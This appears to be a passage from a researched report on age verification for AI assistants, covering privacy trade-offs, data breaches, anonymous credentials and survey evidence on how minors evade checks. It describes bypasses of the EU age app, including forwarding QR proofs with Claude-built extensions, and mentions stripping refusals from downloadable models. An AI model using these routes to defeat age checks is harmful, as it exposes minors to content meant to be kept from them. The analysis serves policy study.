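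| Method | Data collected | Who sees it | How long they keep it | What it could be linked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date, true or false | The provider | Usually as long as the account exists | The account |
| Document check | Name, birth date, photo and often an address, usually with a selfie | The checking company | Up to 7 days for ChatGPT; varies elsewhere | Legal identity, and the services the person uses |
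| Bank or government login | A birth date already on record | The bank or agency; the service receives an age, and sometimes a name | Varies | The services a customer visits, and when |
| Face scan | A photo or short video | The checking company, or nobody if the software runs on the phone | Up to 7 days for ChatGPT; varies elsewhere | Other photos of the same face |
| Inference | Topics, times and patterns of use | The provider | OpenAI's help page gives no period | Everything else in the account |
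| Device age signal | A birth date | The operating system's maker; apps see only a range | As long as the setting remains | The apps a child uses |
| Parental consent | A parent's email address, card or ID | The provider or its contractor | US rules require prompt deletion of a parent's ID | The parent's identity and the child's account |
| Anonymous credential | A document, shown once | The issuer; the service sees only "over 18" | Depends on the issuer | Nothing, in the best designs |

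The privacy of face scans is disputed. Australia's trial called them privacy-friendly because the user gives no name. Lueks and colleagues disagree because a face is sensitive data that, unlike a password, nobody can change after a leak. Both points are reasonable, but the disagreement mostly disappears if the software runs on the user's phone and sends only the result.

A bank already knows its customer's age, but if the customer uses a bank login to prove it when opening a gambling site, the bank also learns about the gambling. Lueks and colleagues think this is very hard, perhaps impossible, to prevent when the check and the visit happen together.

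### What Persona and OpenAI each learn

Suppose ChatGPT wrongly moves a 34-year-old woman into its teen version and she decides to verify her age. According to OpenAI, the data moves as follows:

1. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. The photo of the ID must show her name, birth date and face, but she may cover the document number.
2. Persona sends OpenAI her date of birth or an estimate of her age. OpenAI doesn't receive the selfie or the ID.
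3. Persona deletes the images within seven days of the check.

OpenAI doesn't run age prediction on verified accounts, so it also suggests verification to people who don't want their age predicted, if their account offers the option. They can end the ongoing analysis of their activity by showing a stranger their face or passport once.

OpenAI needs to know only that she is over 18, which is true of more than 260 million Americans. Her date of birth narrows that to about 10,000 people, because American adults were born on roughly 25,000 different days. In a town with 25,000 adults, a given date belongs to about one person on average. If her chats mention where she lives, the date may be enough to identify her.

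Persona knows her face and perhaps her name, while OpenAI has her conversations. To return the result to the right account, the companies need some reference that connects their records. Anyone who obtained both companies' records before Persona deleted its own could use that reference to link them.

She can't check that deletion happens. In February 2026, security researchers found nearly 2,500 files of Persona's website code on an open server. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the files listed 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that connects a person with terrorism. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that users' devices already download this code and that clients choose only the checks they need. Persona's own *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) says that the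 company disabled the site within an hour of learning about the report and that no customer data was affected.

The episode showed that a company checking ages for a chatbot also sells much more thorough background checks. It was not a leak of identity documents, but it raised questions about how long data is kept. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the researchers asked why OpenAI's policy listed one year for biometric data while Persona's code contained a three-year cap. The cap doesn't prove that anyone keeps data that long, and OpenAI now promises a seven-day limit. Persona says its clients control deletion, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), so the promise depends on OpenAI's instructions as well as Persona's conduct.

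Gioino found that Discord, a chat platform that briefly tried Persona, had said face scans never left the user's device, while an archived help page said Persona might store submissions for up to seven days. Song said Persona had deleted submissions immediately. These statements may describe different vendors or different steps, but a user being scanned had no way of knowing which one applied.

### Why a link to conversations matters

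Bellovin (2025) points out in *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification* that if the law requires age checks only for sexual content, being in an age-checking company's database shows that a person wanted to view pornography. A record that someone uses ChatGPT reveals far less, since more than a billion people use it.

An assistant's provider holds the sensitive record, which may contain months of questions about an illness, a failing marriage or a debt. Users often keep such conversations to themselves, as most of the young Americans who asked a chatbot for mental health advice did. A birth date from a verified document makes it easier for a hacker, or a lawyer with a court order, to show who asked the questions.

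How much privacy a user loses to an age check depends on what their account already contains. A subscriber who pays by card has probably already given OpenAI a name, so verification reveals little new. Someone who signed up with a throwaway email address because they wanted to ask about something they couldn't discuss openly loses the most, and may decide not to ask.

### Leaks of identity documents

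In 2025, hackers obtained images of government IDs belonging to more than 70,000 Discord users through 5CA, which handled customer support for Discord. According to Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025), the images came from users who had appealed a decision about their age.

The people exposed were therefore largely those who had told Discord its age check was wrong. A company can delete documents promptly after the main check and still leave copies in emails and support tickets from people who complain. An age check that wrongly flags more adults as minors also creates a greater privacy risk, because more adults have to send documents to correct the mistake.

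The same year, hackers broke into Tea, an app where women warn each other about men. Bellovin notes that its database held selfies and driving licence data that the company had used to check that users were women. Tea was not checking ages, but a company that checks ages with a selfie and a licence collects the same data.

A far larger case followed in 2026, involving IDScan, which checks identity documents for bars, car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. Staff scan a customer's licence at the door, and the scan goes to IDScan's cloud storage. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a criminal marketplace was selling access to those scans, along with 10 million identity cards and more than 3 million travel documents. IDScan posted a notice on 4 September but told search engines not to list it.

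The company later gave US states a much lower figure of at least 13 to 15 million stolen licences, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). The two numbers could both be right if businesses had scanned the average licence about ten times, but the sellers may also have exaggerated, and IDScan says its own count may change. Thieves could steal this data because the scanners kept copies of the licences, which a doorman checking them by eye would not have done.

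Quick deletion limits such losses. A company that checks 100,000 people a week and deletes each file after seven days holds about 100,000 people's documents at any time. If it kept each file for a year, it would hold 5.2 million people's documents, and if it kept them for three years, 15.6 million. But quick deletion protects less when intruders stay for a long time, and those at IDScan had access to its systems for at least several months. Even with seven-day deletion, an intruder who stayed for 13 weeks could copy each week's new files before they were deleted and leave with 1.3 million people's documents.

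### The cost of analysing everyone

The privacy loss from age inference is easier to overlook because inference doesn't create a collection of passports that could be stolen. To find minors who gave a false age, OpenAI has to analyse adults' accounts too. In the earlier example of a billion users, the software would analyse the accounts of 900 million adults to find at most 100 million minors.

Lueks and colleagues worry that age inference makes surveillance seem normal and gives companies a reason to keep more data, since a longer history makes age easier to predict. It could also give companies a reason to push people into creating accounts. Australia's trial counted some much broader methods as inference, including checks of electoral rolls, school years and email history from outside the service.

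Inferring age from conversations uses them for a new purpose, and a person who agreed to have a question answered may not have agreed to be classified. The usual defence is that the provider has the conversations anyway. Lueks and colleagues partly accept this, and approve of inference where a service analyses its own data, because no other company learns anything. Their reason seems right as far as new leaks are concerned, but it doesn't address consent.

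Cautious users may also be more likely to have to show an ID. OpenAI defaults to the teen version when it is unsure of a user's age, and it may be unsure more often about adults with new accounts and short histories.

In a 2024 Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, adults were less comfortable with inference than with any other method. Only 16% were comfortable with a company tracking their online activity to guess their age, compared with about 38% for a face scan or voice recording and about two-thirds for showing an identity card. Few had probably thought about how much advertisers already track them, but the size of the gap suggests that people would not choose inference, even though they would never notice the check.

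### Whether people leave

More people support age checks than are willing to go through them. Lueks and colleagues report that 71% of American adults in one survey favoured age verification for social media, but two-thirds in another were uncomfortable uploading a government ID to verify their age. In a 2025 British poll, only 37% said they would prove their age to use social media, and 19% to use a dating app.

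Polls are weak evidence of what people do, and there is less evidence about actual behaviour. Traffic to pornography sites fell sharply after the United Kingdom began enforcing age checks in the summer of 2025. Some of the lost visitors were adults who refused to prove their age. Others were minors the law was meant to stop, or people who had hidden their location and were no longer counted as UK visitors, so we can't tell from the fall how many adults left.

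Companies seem to fear losing users. In February 2026, Discord announced that all accounts would start with teen settings. After an immediate backlash, it clarified the next day that most people would never need to show an ID.

No comparable figures exist for assistants, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many people start a check and give up. The effect is probably smaller for ChatGPT than for a pornography site, because an adult who refuses to verify can usually continue in the teen version. A Claude user who refuses a required check may have to switch to another service.

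### How an anonymous credential works

An *anonymous credential* is a digitally signed statement that lets its holder prove a fact without revealing their identity. A digital signature is a number that only the signer can produce but anyone can check, and it stops matching if someone alters the statement. For an adult who wants to use ChatGPT, a credential could work like this:

1. The adult shows a passport to an issuer, such as a government agency or a bank. The issuer checks it once.
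2. The issuer signs a credential that includes the fact "over 18". The phone stores it in a wallet app, together with a secret number that never leaves the phone.
3. ChatGPT asks the phone to prove that its user is over 18.
4. The phone produces a proof from the credential and sends it.
5. ChatGPT uses the issuer's published key to check the proof. It learns that a trusted issuer has confirmed some adult's age, but not which adult.
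6. When another service asks, the phone produces a new proof that looks unrelated to the previous one.

Simply showing the signed credential would not be private, because its signature is unique and would act like a serial number. Two services could compare notes, and the issuer could recognise its own signature. Lueks and colleagues list three properties that prevent this:

| Property | What it means | What it prevents |
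|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | The phone reveals "over 18" and hides the name and birth date | A service building a profile from the document |
| Issuer unlinkability | The issuer can't recognise where someone uses the credential | A bank learning that its customer visits a gambling site |
| Verifier unlinkability | Services can't recognise the same person from two proofs | Services tracking someone from one visit to the next |

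A simpler design gives the phone a batch of one-time vouchers, each serving as proof that its holder is over 18. Services can't link two visits as long as the phone never reuses a voucher. But each voucher has a serial number that the issuer has seen, so the issuer and a service could together work out who used it.

### Proving something without showing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a friend who can't distinguish red from green might doubt that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would guess right half the time, so the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct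 answers, the friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

Computers can do something similar with arithmetic. The small example below uses a method the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 2⁷, which is 128, becomes 13.

- The phone's secret is 7. The service knows only the number 13, which is 2⁷.
- The phone picks a random number, say 5, and sends 2⁵. That is 32, which becomes 9.
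- The service replies with a random challenge, say 3.
- The phone calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. In this arithmetic the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so it subtracts 22 and sends 4.
- The service checks that 2⁴ equals 9 × 13³. Both sides come to 16, so it accepts.

The two sides match because 2 to the power of (5 + 3 × 7) is the same as 2⁵ × (2⁷)³. A phone that doesn't know the secret can prepare for one of the 11 possible challenges but will fail the others. The service can't work out the secret from the answer, 4, because the random number, 5 here, could have made the answer anything. Anyone could find a secret this small by trying all the possibilities, so real systems use far larger numbers.

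In this example, the 13 would identify the phone on every visit, so an anonymous credential has to hide that number too. In a method that Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published in 2001, the phone proves that it has a valid signature from the issuer without showing the signature. Cryptographers have studied such schemes for over two decades, so this part of the technology is mature. Google has proposed a newer method that would create the proof directly from a modern passport or identity card, but Lueks and colleagues caution that it is complex and that other experts have yet to verify it.

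The cryptography protects only the proof of age. A service can still see the user's internet address, so Bellovin recommends sending requests to the issuer through Tor, a network that hides it. People also usually log in to an assistant. An anonymous credential would keep a user's passport from Persona and their birth date from OpenAI, but it wouldn't make an account anonymous if the user had already registered it under their own name.

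### The European Union's app

The EU is trying to put this idea into practice. On 15 April 2026, the European Commission (2026) announced that an age verification app was ready for use and described it as "completely anonymous". The app is a template with public source code that each country can adapt into its own version. A user sets it up with a passport or identity card. When a website requires proof of age, the user scans a QR code, and the app shows the site only whether they are old enough.

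France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland were the first to plan versions of the EU's age verification app, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Commission unveils ‘technically ready’ age verification app to protect children online*. Later that month, the European Commission (2026) urged every member state to offer the app by the end of the year, on its own or inside the European Digital Identity Wallet, a broader app for documents such as driving licences.

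Member states were supposed to provide the wallet by 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. By December, a Latvian official expected almost no country to meet it and the launch to come in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission had still not finished the certification rules.

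It is also unclear how anonymous the app will be in practice. EU law requires the full wallet to have all three privacy properties above. In March, Lueks and colleagues warned that the simpler "mini wallet", then on trial in five countries, did not guarantee unlinkability. TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* says the app uses zero-knowledge proofs. Both could be true if the design changed after March, or if it supports such proofs without making every country use them. To judge how anonymous the app is, users would need to know which version their government had built.

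The app's security problems appeared within hours. Paul Moore, a security consultant, showed in April that he could get past its protections in under two minutes. heise online's *EU age verification app* reports that the app stored its PIN insecurely, that editing a settings file reset the limit on wrong guesses, and that one click turned off the fingerprint or face lock. Baptiste Robert, a French hacker, confirmed the findings. A child with a parent's phone could have exploited these flaws, but they were ordinary programming mistakes that better software could correct.

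In July, Moore showed two ways to bypass an updated version, using browser extensions he built in minutes with Claude. One imitated the app but skipped the document scan. The other forwarded a website's QR code to a distant phone, which automatically sent back a genuine proof.

The forwarded proof is the more serious problem because it is genuine. A real adult's credential produced it, and the website can't detect that the adult is somewhere else. Better privacy makes forwarding harder to detect. If one phone supplies proofs for 10,000 teenagers and the proofs are unlinkable, they appear to come from 10,000 different adults.

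The Commission replied that it also relies on parents, and that the app is meant to prevent "unintended exposure" to inappropriate content. TechRepublic's *EU Declares New Digital Age Verification App Ready for Deployment* reported that a senior EU official had said much the same in April, acknowledging that people could bypass the app. In *Anonymous age verification* (2026), the computer scientist Peter Gutmann defends imperfect age checks more generally. He compares them with rules against speeding and littering, and argues that solving even half the problem would make a huge difference.

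This defence works well for a check that stops an eight-year-old from opening a pornographic page by accident, but less well for assistants. A 16-year-old who wants the adult version of ChatGPT is looking for it deliberately, and will have a reason to install an extension if a classmate recommends one.

### Limits that better software won't remove

Bellovin, who designed a credential system of this kind, thinks the technical side is fairly straightforward but the rest may be impossible in some countries. His largest concern is the issuer. He imagines Chris, an older person who doesn't drive and lives with an adult child in the rural United States. To get a credential, Chris must find an old birth certificate and other papers, then ask for a lift to an office 80 kilometres away, and may have to explain the trip. Estonia's compulsory digital identity card avoids most of this, but the United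 States and the United Kingdom have no national identity card.

Bellovin (2026) says in *Anonymous age verification* that anonymous age checks are possible in principle if users can give an issuer suitable evidence. If some users can't, anonymity may be a privilege. Lueks and colleagues describe a future in which German citizens prove their age privately, foreign visitors have to upload a passport, and some people are denied access altogether.

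Issuers also need supervision, because some will check documents carelessly and people who want to cheat will seek out those issuers. Governments will want to audit issuers, so issuers may have to keep records of names, addresses and documents. A thief could steal those records, although with the best credentials the records would not show which services anyone had used.

*Lending* is harder to prevent. The Camenisch–Lysyanskaya system discourages it by making the secret valuable, since anyone who shares the secret gives away everything it unlocks. If it unlocks only a proof of age, an older brother has little to lose by sharing it. Bellovin concludes that people would guard the credential properly only if it had other uses, such as opening a bank account.

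But a credential that people need for everything can be used to control them. Issuers must be able to cancel credentials because phones get stolen, and an authoritarian government could use the same power to cut a critic off from social media, banking and work at once. Other remedies reduce privacy more directly. A face scan at every login would catch the younger brother but bring back the scan the credential was supposed to replace.

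Cryptographers have designed credentials that allow a fixed number of anonymous proofs a day, such as ten, and identify anyone who exceeds the limit. This would stop one phone from serving 10,000 teenagers while leaving ordinary users anonymous. It would not stop an older brother from passing the check for a younger sibling, who needs his help only once if ChatGPT stores the result. Checking more often would make lending a credential less convenient, but it would also annoy adults.

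The last objection is that websites will ask for proof of age more often if it is easy to give. Few websites ask for a passport today, because most visitors would leave. If a proof takes one tap and reveals nothing, a cautious lawyer may recommend requiring one on any site with a page unsuitable for children. Lueks and colleagues give Wikipedia as an example, and add that a wallet able to prove age could also prove nationality, gender or the right to live in a country.

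*EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission proposed extending age checks to app stores, games and AI services, with the wallet as the long-term method. Moore expects that anonymous checks will fail and that governments will then require people to prove who they are. His own demonstrations support the first prediction well, but the second is a guess about politics. A government could also respond to failure by accepting an imperfect barrier, as the Commission says it does.

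To address concerns about abuse, the European Commission asks for independent security reviews and says it will publish lists of trusted issuers and apps. Lueks and colleagues want stricter rules. They want the law itself to require unlinkability, selective disclosure and methods that outside experts can examine, and to forbid companies to keep data after confirming someone's age. A general duty to "minimise data" would be too vague, because a batch of traceable vouchers might satisfy it.

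### Ranking the methods by their side effects

Lueks and colleagues conclude that no available method is at once effective, unintrusive and popular. Since children can get around strict and lenient checks alike, they prefer checks that are slightly less reliable but do much less damage. Their order of preference is:

1. Parental controls on the child's device
2. A face scan or document check that runs entirely on the device
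3. Wallet credentials with zero-knowledge proofs

Where criminal law forbids giving something to minors, they consider a credential the minimum, because parental controls give the service no evidence that anyone checked the user's age. They advise against sending users to an outside company at the moment of access, as ChatGPT does with Persona. They also acknowledge that relying on devices would give Apple and Google more power.

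The ranking depends on the claim that people can evade intrusive and unintrusive checks about equally easily. This claim is more convincing for a website without accounts than for an assistant. Lueks and colleagues themselves consider age inference hard to evade because an account's history is difficult to fake, so a provider that gave up inference to protect privacy might lose a useful way to find minors.

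Providers also could not yet rely on the most private method alone. The *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, finds that many of the most private designs are among the least available. It recommends accepting several kinds of proof and letting users choose a more private one if they have it. For ChatGPT, that would mean accepting a wallet proof from an adult in Spain who has one, and still offering the selfie or ID check to people like Chris.

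## How do minors get around age checks, and how many do?

Australia's age limit for social media is the largest test so far of a rule that relies on age checks. A year after it took effect, most of the children who had used the restricted platforms were still using them. Nobody had checked the ages of many of these children, so they had nothing to evade. There is much less evidence on AI assistants, and some ways of getting around a check work differently on them.

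### How a check fails

A child can get around an age check by giving a false age, using another person's face, document or account, or fooling the camera. They can also switch to a service that doesn't check, or use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in a country that doesn't require age checks. A VPN sends their internet traffic through a computer in another place, so websites detect that computer's location instead of theirs.

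eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) shows how common most of these routes are. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the rule began and again in March and April 2026. The table covers the 357 who still had an account at the second survey. Children could give more than one reason.

| Why the child still had an account | Share |
|---|---|
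| The platform had not yet asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account gave an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
| Another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| The child used a VPN | 7.4% |

The first and third rows don't describe evasion. A 15-year-old whose face scan comes out as 17 may not have tried to deceive it. But the first two rows may often describe the same child, because a platform has less reason to question an account with a stated age of 18, and a false birth date entered years ago could be why the platform never asked.

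eSafety blamed the platforms for most of the retained accounts. The children's answers support that, although some children may have preferred to blame the platform rather than admit to a lie. eSafety was also investigating five of the platforms at the time.

False ages were common before the rule. Silicon UK's *Most children bypass social media age restrictions* reports that 84% of Australians aged 8 to 12 had used a social media or messaging service in 2024, although nearly all of these services had a minimum age of 13. eSafety (2025) found that many of the services asked new users only to state their age. In the UK, Ofcom found in 2024 that 22% of social media users aged 8 to 17 had a profile that gave their age as 18 or over.

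Platforms have made some of their newer checks easy to pass. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), some platforms let under-16s repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over. As with the voice checks that Stewart and colleagues tested, extra attempts make a child more likely to pass. Some platforms also invited users who had already given a younger age to prove they were 16.

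### Accounts removed in Australia

Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 310,000 others by early March. Australia has about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so 4.7 million is more than two accounts per child. Many children had accounts on several platforms, and some of those accounts were inactive. eSafety warns that the total doesn't show how many children lost access.

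Meta (2026) reported removing more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by 30 June, over 500,000 of them before the law took effect. By 6 December its total had roughly doubled to 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Meta credited AI that looks for underage users, easier reporting for parents and better blocking of repeat sign-ups.

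A rising total of removed underage accounts can mean better enforcement or more evasion. A child who opens three accounts in turn and has each one removed adds three to the total, and may then open another.

### What surveys of Australian children found

Surveys can count children instead of accounts. eSafety questioned parents as well as children. ProPakistani's *Over 60% Australian Teens Are Still Using Social Media Despite The Ban* (2026) describes a survey by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, and AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes one by the research company Pureprofile. Academics published two more studies, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* by Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) and one reported in Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16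 ban* (2026).

| Survey | Who took part | Result after the rule began |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety, parents, January to February 2026 | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | Children with an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3% |
| eSafety, children, March to April 2026 | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | Those with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%; those using a restricted platform fell from 85.9% to 81.5% |
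| Molly Rose Foundation, March 2026 | 1,050 children aged 12 to 15 | 61% of earlier users still had an active account |
| Barnes and colleagues, three months after the start | 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 | More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms |
| Pureprofile, published June 2026 | Under-16s | 78% still used social media |
| James Cook and Deakin universities, July 2026 | 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 | 105 (77%) had kept or opened an account |

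The survey results differ less than they seem to, because the surveys measured different things. The highest figures include any use, even watching YouTube without logging in, which the law allows. The lowest figures are the share of all children with accounts, including children who never had one in the total. In eSafety's survey, about 37% of the children had an account both before and after the law took effect. They made up roughly 71% of those who had one before, which is fairly close to the Molly Rose Foundation's 61%.

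The 37% fall reported in The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) comes from parents' answers, while children's own answers imply a fall of about 20%. The parents' survey included younger children, which may explain some of the difference, but parents may also have missed accounts. Among children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the rule began, so the children's figure is probably more accurate.

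The study still has weaknesses. The same children were a few months older at the second survey, and social media use normally rises with age, which would hide some of the rule's effect. Meta had also removed many accounts before the law took effect, so some children may have lost theirs before the first survey.

Barnes and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing teenagers just under and just over 16, as the Australian finance site Switzer explains. Anything that changed for all teenagers, such as the start of a school term, should affect both groups. Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* reports that daily use stayed the same at ages 12 and 13, fell from 78% to 69% at 14 and 15, and rose by 9% among the older group.

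If daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds would have followed the same trend as among older teenagers without the rule, then the rule reduced it by more than the nine points it fell. But with 408 people split into three age groups, changes of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. The result for 12- and 13-year-olds also fits poorly with the expectation that checks work best on younger children.

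About two-thirds of the under-16s in that study had encountered an age check, according to EducationHQ's *Australia's social media age restrictions showing limited early impact*. Pureprofile found that only 31% had had a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. This suggests that face scans wrongly passed about 15% of all the children surveyed.

In the July study, some teenagers who lost an account still had access through another. Of the 136 teenagers, 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or opened one. These figures total 162, so at least 26 teenagers had done both. The teenagers' daily use was similar to that of another group surveyed in February 2024, though other things besides the law could have changed in the more than two years between the surveys. The researchers suggested that weak enforcement and simple workarounds were limiting the rule's effect.

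### Pornography checks in the UK and the United States

Since 25 July 2025, the UK has required effective age checks on pornography and some other material harmful to children. VPN companies reported sharp rises in demand within hours. Proton, for example, said its UK sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%, but that increase is hard to interpret without the starting number.

Ofcom's *Online Nation* report for 2025 found that daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from about 650,000 before the age checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November.

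Traffic also moved to sites without age checks. Pornhub, which introduced checks, said in October 2025 that its UK traffic had fallen by 77%, while Ofcom reported that visitors to pornography sites overall had fallen by almost a third. The Washington Post examined 90 of the most popular sites and found that all 14 without checks had gained UK visitors. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) also describes large increases at sites that ignored the law. UK traffic counts miss VPN users, so actual viewing probably fell by less.

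More than 20 American states have similar laws, most of which apply to sites where at least a third of the material is pornographic. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues studied the laws' effects by comparing Google searches in each state that had one with searches in a weighted mix of states that did not. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%.

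The first two percentages don't cancel out, because they start from different totals. If people had made 100 searches for Pornhub and 40 for the other site, searches for Pornhub would fall by 51 and searches for the other site would rise by only 19. The study also didn't isolate the effect of age checks, because Pornhub blocked all visitors from most of these states, and many people were reacting to that block.

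### Why VPN figures don't show how many minors evade checks

VPN companies rarely know their users' ages, and adults have their own privacy reasons to avoid a check.

The number of daily VPN users in Britain rose by about 750,000, from 650,000 to 1.4 million, but this total doesn't show how many of the new users were minors. Ofcom has estimated that about 14 million UK adults watch pornography online, and if about 5% of them had started using a VPN each day, they would account for nearly all of the rise. Just under a fifth of the UK's roughly 4 million people aged 13 to 17 could also account for it, as could a mix of adults and minors.

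To distinguish minors' behaviour from adults', researchers have to study children directly. Before the checks began, Ofcom recorded what children did on their own devices. It found that 8% of those aged 8 to 14 visited a pornography site or app in a month, including 19% of boys aged 13 and 14. Repeating this measurement after July 2025 would reveal far more about minors than counting VPN downloads.

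eSafety's survey offers another direct figure. The 7.4% who kept an account with a VPN were about 3% of all the children surveyed. That is lower than the publicity about VPNs might suggest, but most of these children had easier ways to keep an account. More might turn to VPNs if platforms closed the easier routes.

### What carries over to assistants

Minors can get past an assistant's age checks in much the same ways as they get past TikTok's, by entering a false birth date, using a parent's tablet, or having an older sibling do the face scan. A VPN may help less, because it changes a user's apparent location but not the age in the Apple or Google account that the Claude app relies on.

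In Weekly SA Mirror's *Lessons from Australia's social media ban for kids*, Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein points out that teenagers have reasons to evade age checks, since they face no penalty for staying on social media and risk exclusion if they leave while their friends remain. The article suggests that staying offline could become normal if three-quarters of teenagers really left. In an early sign of such a shift, the share of children in eSafety's survey who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%.

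An assistant can help with an essay even if none of the user's friends has an account. A teenager therefore loses less socially by giving up an assistant than by giving up social media, but a rule for assistants can't depend on friends leaving together. Starting again with a new account is also easier, because there are no followers to win back. The user loses saved conversations, though a teenager who wants to hide their age may be glad to lose them.

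**Use without an account.** In Australia, about 13% of the children surveyed had an account before the rule and none afterwards. Most of them, 10% of the whole sample, still used a restricted platform without an account of their own. An assistant that answers people who haven't logged in leaves the same gap, and it has no account history from which to infer their age. The provider could give all these users the teen version, which would close most of the gap but would also restrict adults who don't log in.

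**Assistants inside other products.** Many people use an assistant without opening a dedicated app, because companies build language models into search engines, phones and customer-service windows. In 2023, visitors to a Californian car dealer's website got its ChatGPT-based sales chatbot to write computer code, which it could do because the underlying model was still general-purpose.

The technology think tank ITIF argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that a law against emotional dependence shouldn't cover chatbots in shops, where it considers that risk negligible. That is reasonable, since few teenagers will confide in a car dealer's chatbot. But the exemption should depend on what the chatbot will discuss, or it could also cover a capable assistant with a shop's name on it.

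**School accounts.** Schools know their pupils' ages, so the age on a school-managed account can be more reliable than the age on an account a child opens at home. Google, for example, lets schools set which users are under 18. But a pupil can switch from a restricted school account to a personal one with a false birth date. Work accounts can leave a similar gap. OpenAI introduced its age prediction on consumer plans, so a teenager who borrows a parent's work account may avoid it.

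**Third-party apps.** Developers pay AI companies for access to their models and build their own products on them. The AI company usually deals with the developer and may know nothing about the user. Anthropic lets other organisations offer products built on Claude to minors if they add safeguards, so a 15-year-old barred from the Claude app may legitimately use the same model in a tutoring app. Less careful developers may ask only for a birth year, or not ask about age at all.

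**Downloadable models.** Some companies publish models that anyone can download. Once a model runs on a person's own computer, no provider can check their age, move them to a teen version or alert a parent. People can also remove such a model's refusals and share the altered version. Tech Policy Press warns that age checks could push children towards these models or foreign providers outside a regulator's reach.

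For now, the effort and hardware needed to run a downloadable model probably deter most children. The strongest ones need far more memory than a family laptop has, and the smaller ones give worse answers. But small models keep improving, and a teenager who wants a romantic role-play partner doesn't need the strongest model. ITIF proposes that parents set a "child flag" on a device, which apps and websites with restricted content would have to respect. This could cover third-party apps as well as the big assistants, but someone running a model privately on a laptop would have no reason to make it check for the flag.

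### Do checks protect minors or push them elsewhere?

Some argue that minors who encounter an age check will switch to a worse service. Others reply that many won't bother, so even a check that some minors evade reduces use.

In the UK, visits moved to sites without checks, but total visits also seem to have fallen. In Australia, the share of children using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Use of AI chatbots didn't change significantly. Some of these children may have changed their habits because they were getting older. Moving elsewhere is also harmful only if the new place is more dangerous, and a WhatsApp group of school friends is no worse than TikTok.

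Newswav's *Two thirds of Australian teens still using social media* reports that about 70% of the children still using restricted platforms in the Molly Rose Foundation's survey found it easy to keep using them, so they met a low barrier. If the rule also caused the rise in parents' ignorance, some children have kept their access but no longer have a parent who might notice a problem.

Lueks and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidelines treat a check that minors can easily bypass as ineffective, but also require companies to judge this by the abilities of the children concerned. The guidelines therefore allow for a check that stops most nine-year-olds but few sixteen-year-olds. The value of such a check depends on which group the rule is meant to protect.

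For an assistant with a teen version, a rough calculation shows how many teenagers would have to move to riskier apps to outweigh the benefit of a better age check. Suppose the check catches 30 teenagers using the adult version. Some accept the teen version, which in this example halves their risk, and the others move to companion apps. When Brewster's team posed as adolescents in crisis, companion chatbots gave inappropriate responses about 4.7 times as often as general-purpose assistants, so the example treats them as 4.7 times as risky.

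| Teenagers who move to companion apps | Total risk (30 before the check) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 15.0 |
| 3 of 30 | 27.6 |
| 4 of 30 | 31.8 |
| 10 of 30 | 57.0 |

The check reduces the total risk only if at most 3 of the 30 move. If the teen version removed all the risk, the limit would be 6. These low limits support the worry about displacement more strongly than the traffic figures do.

But the answer depends heavily on where the teenagers go. If they all moved to another mainstream assistant whose adult version was just as risky as the first one's, total risk would stay at 30. It would fall if even one of them accepted the teen version instead. A teenager who wants help with chemistry will probably choose another mainstream assistant or put up with the restrictions. One who wants a sexual or romantic conversation that the teen version refuses has more reason to look for a companion app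 or an altered model. A check could therefore look successful on average while moving the teenagers at greatest risk to the products with the least protection.

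## What does the law now require of assistant providers?

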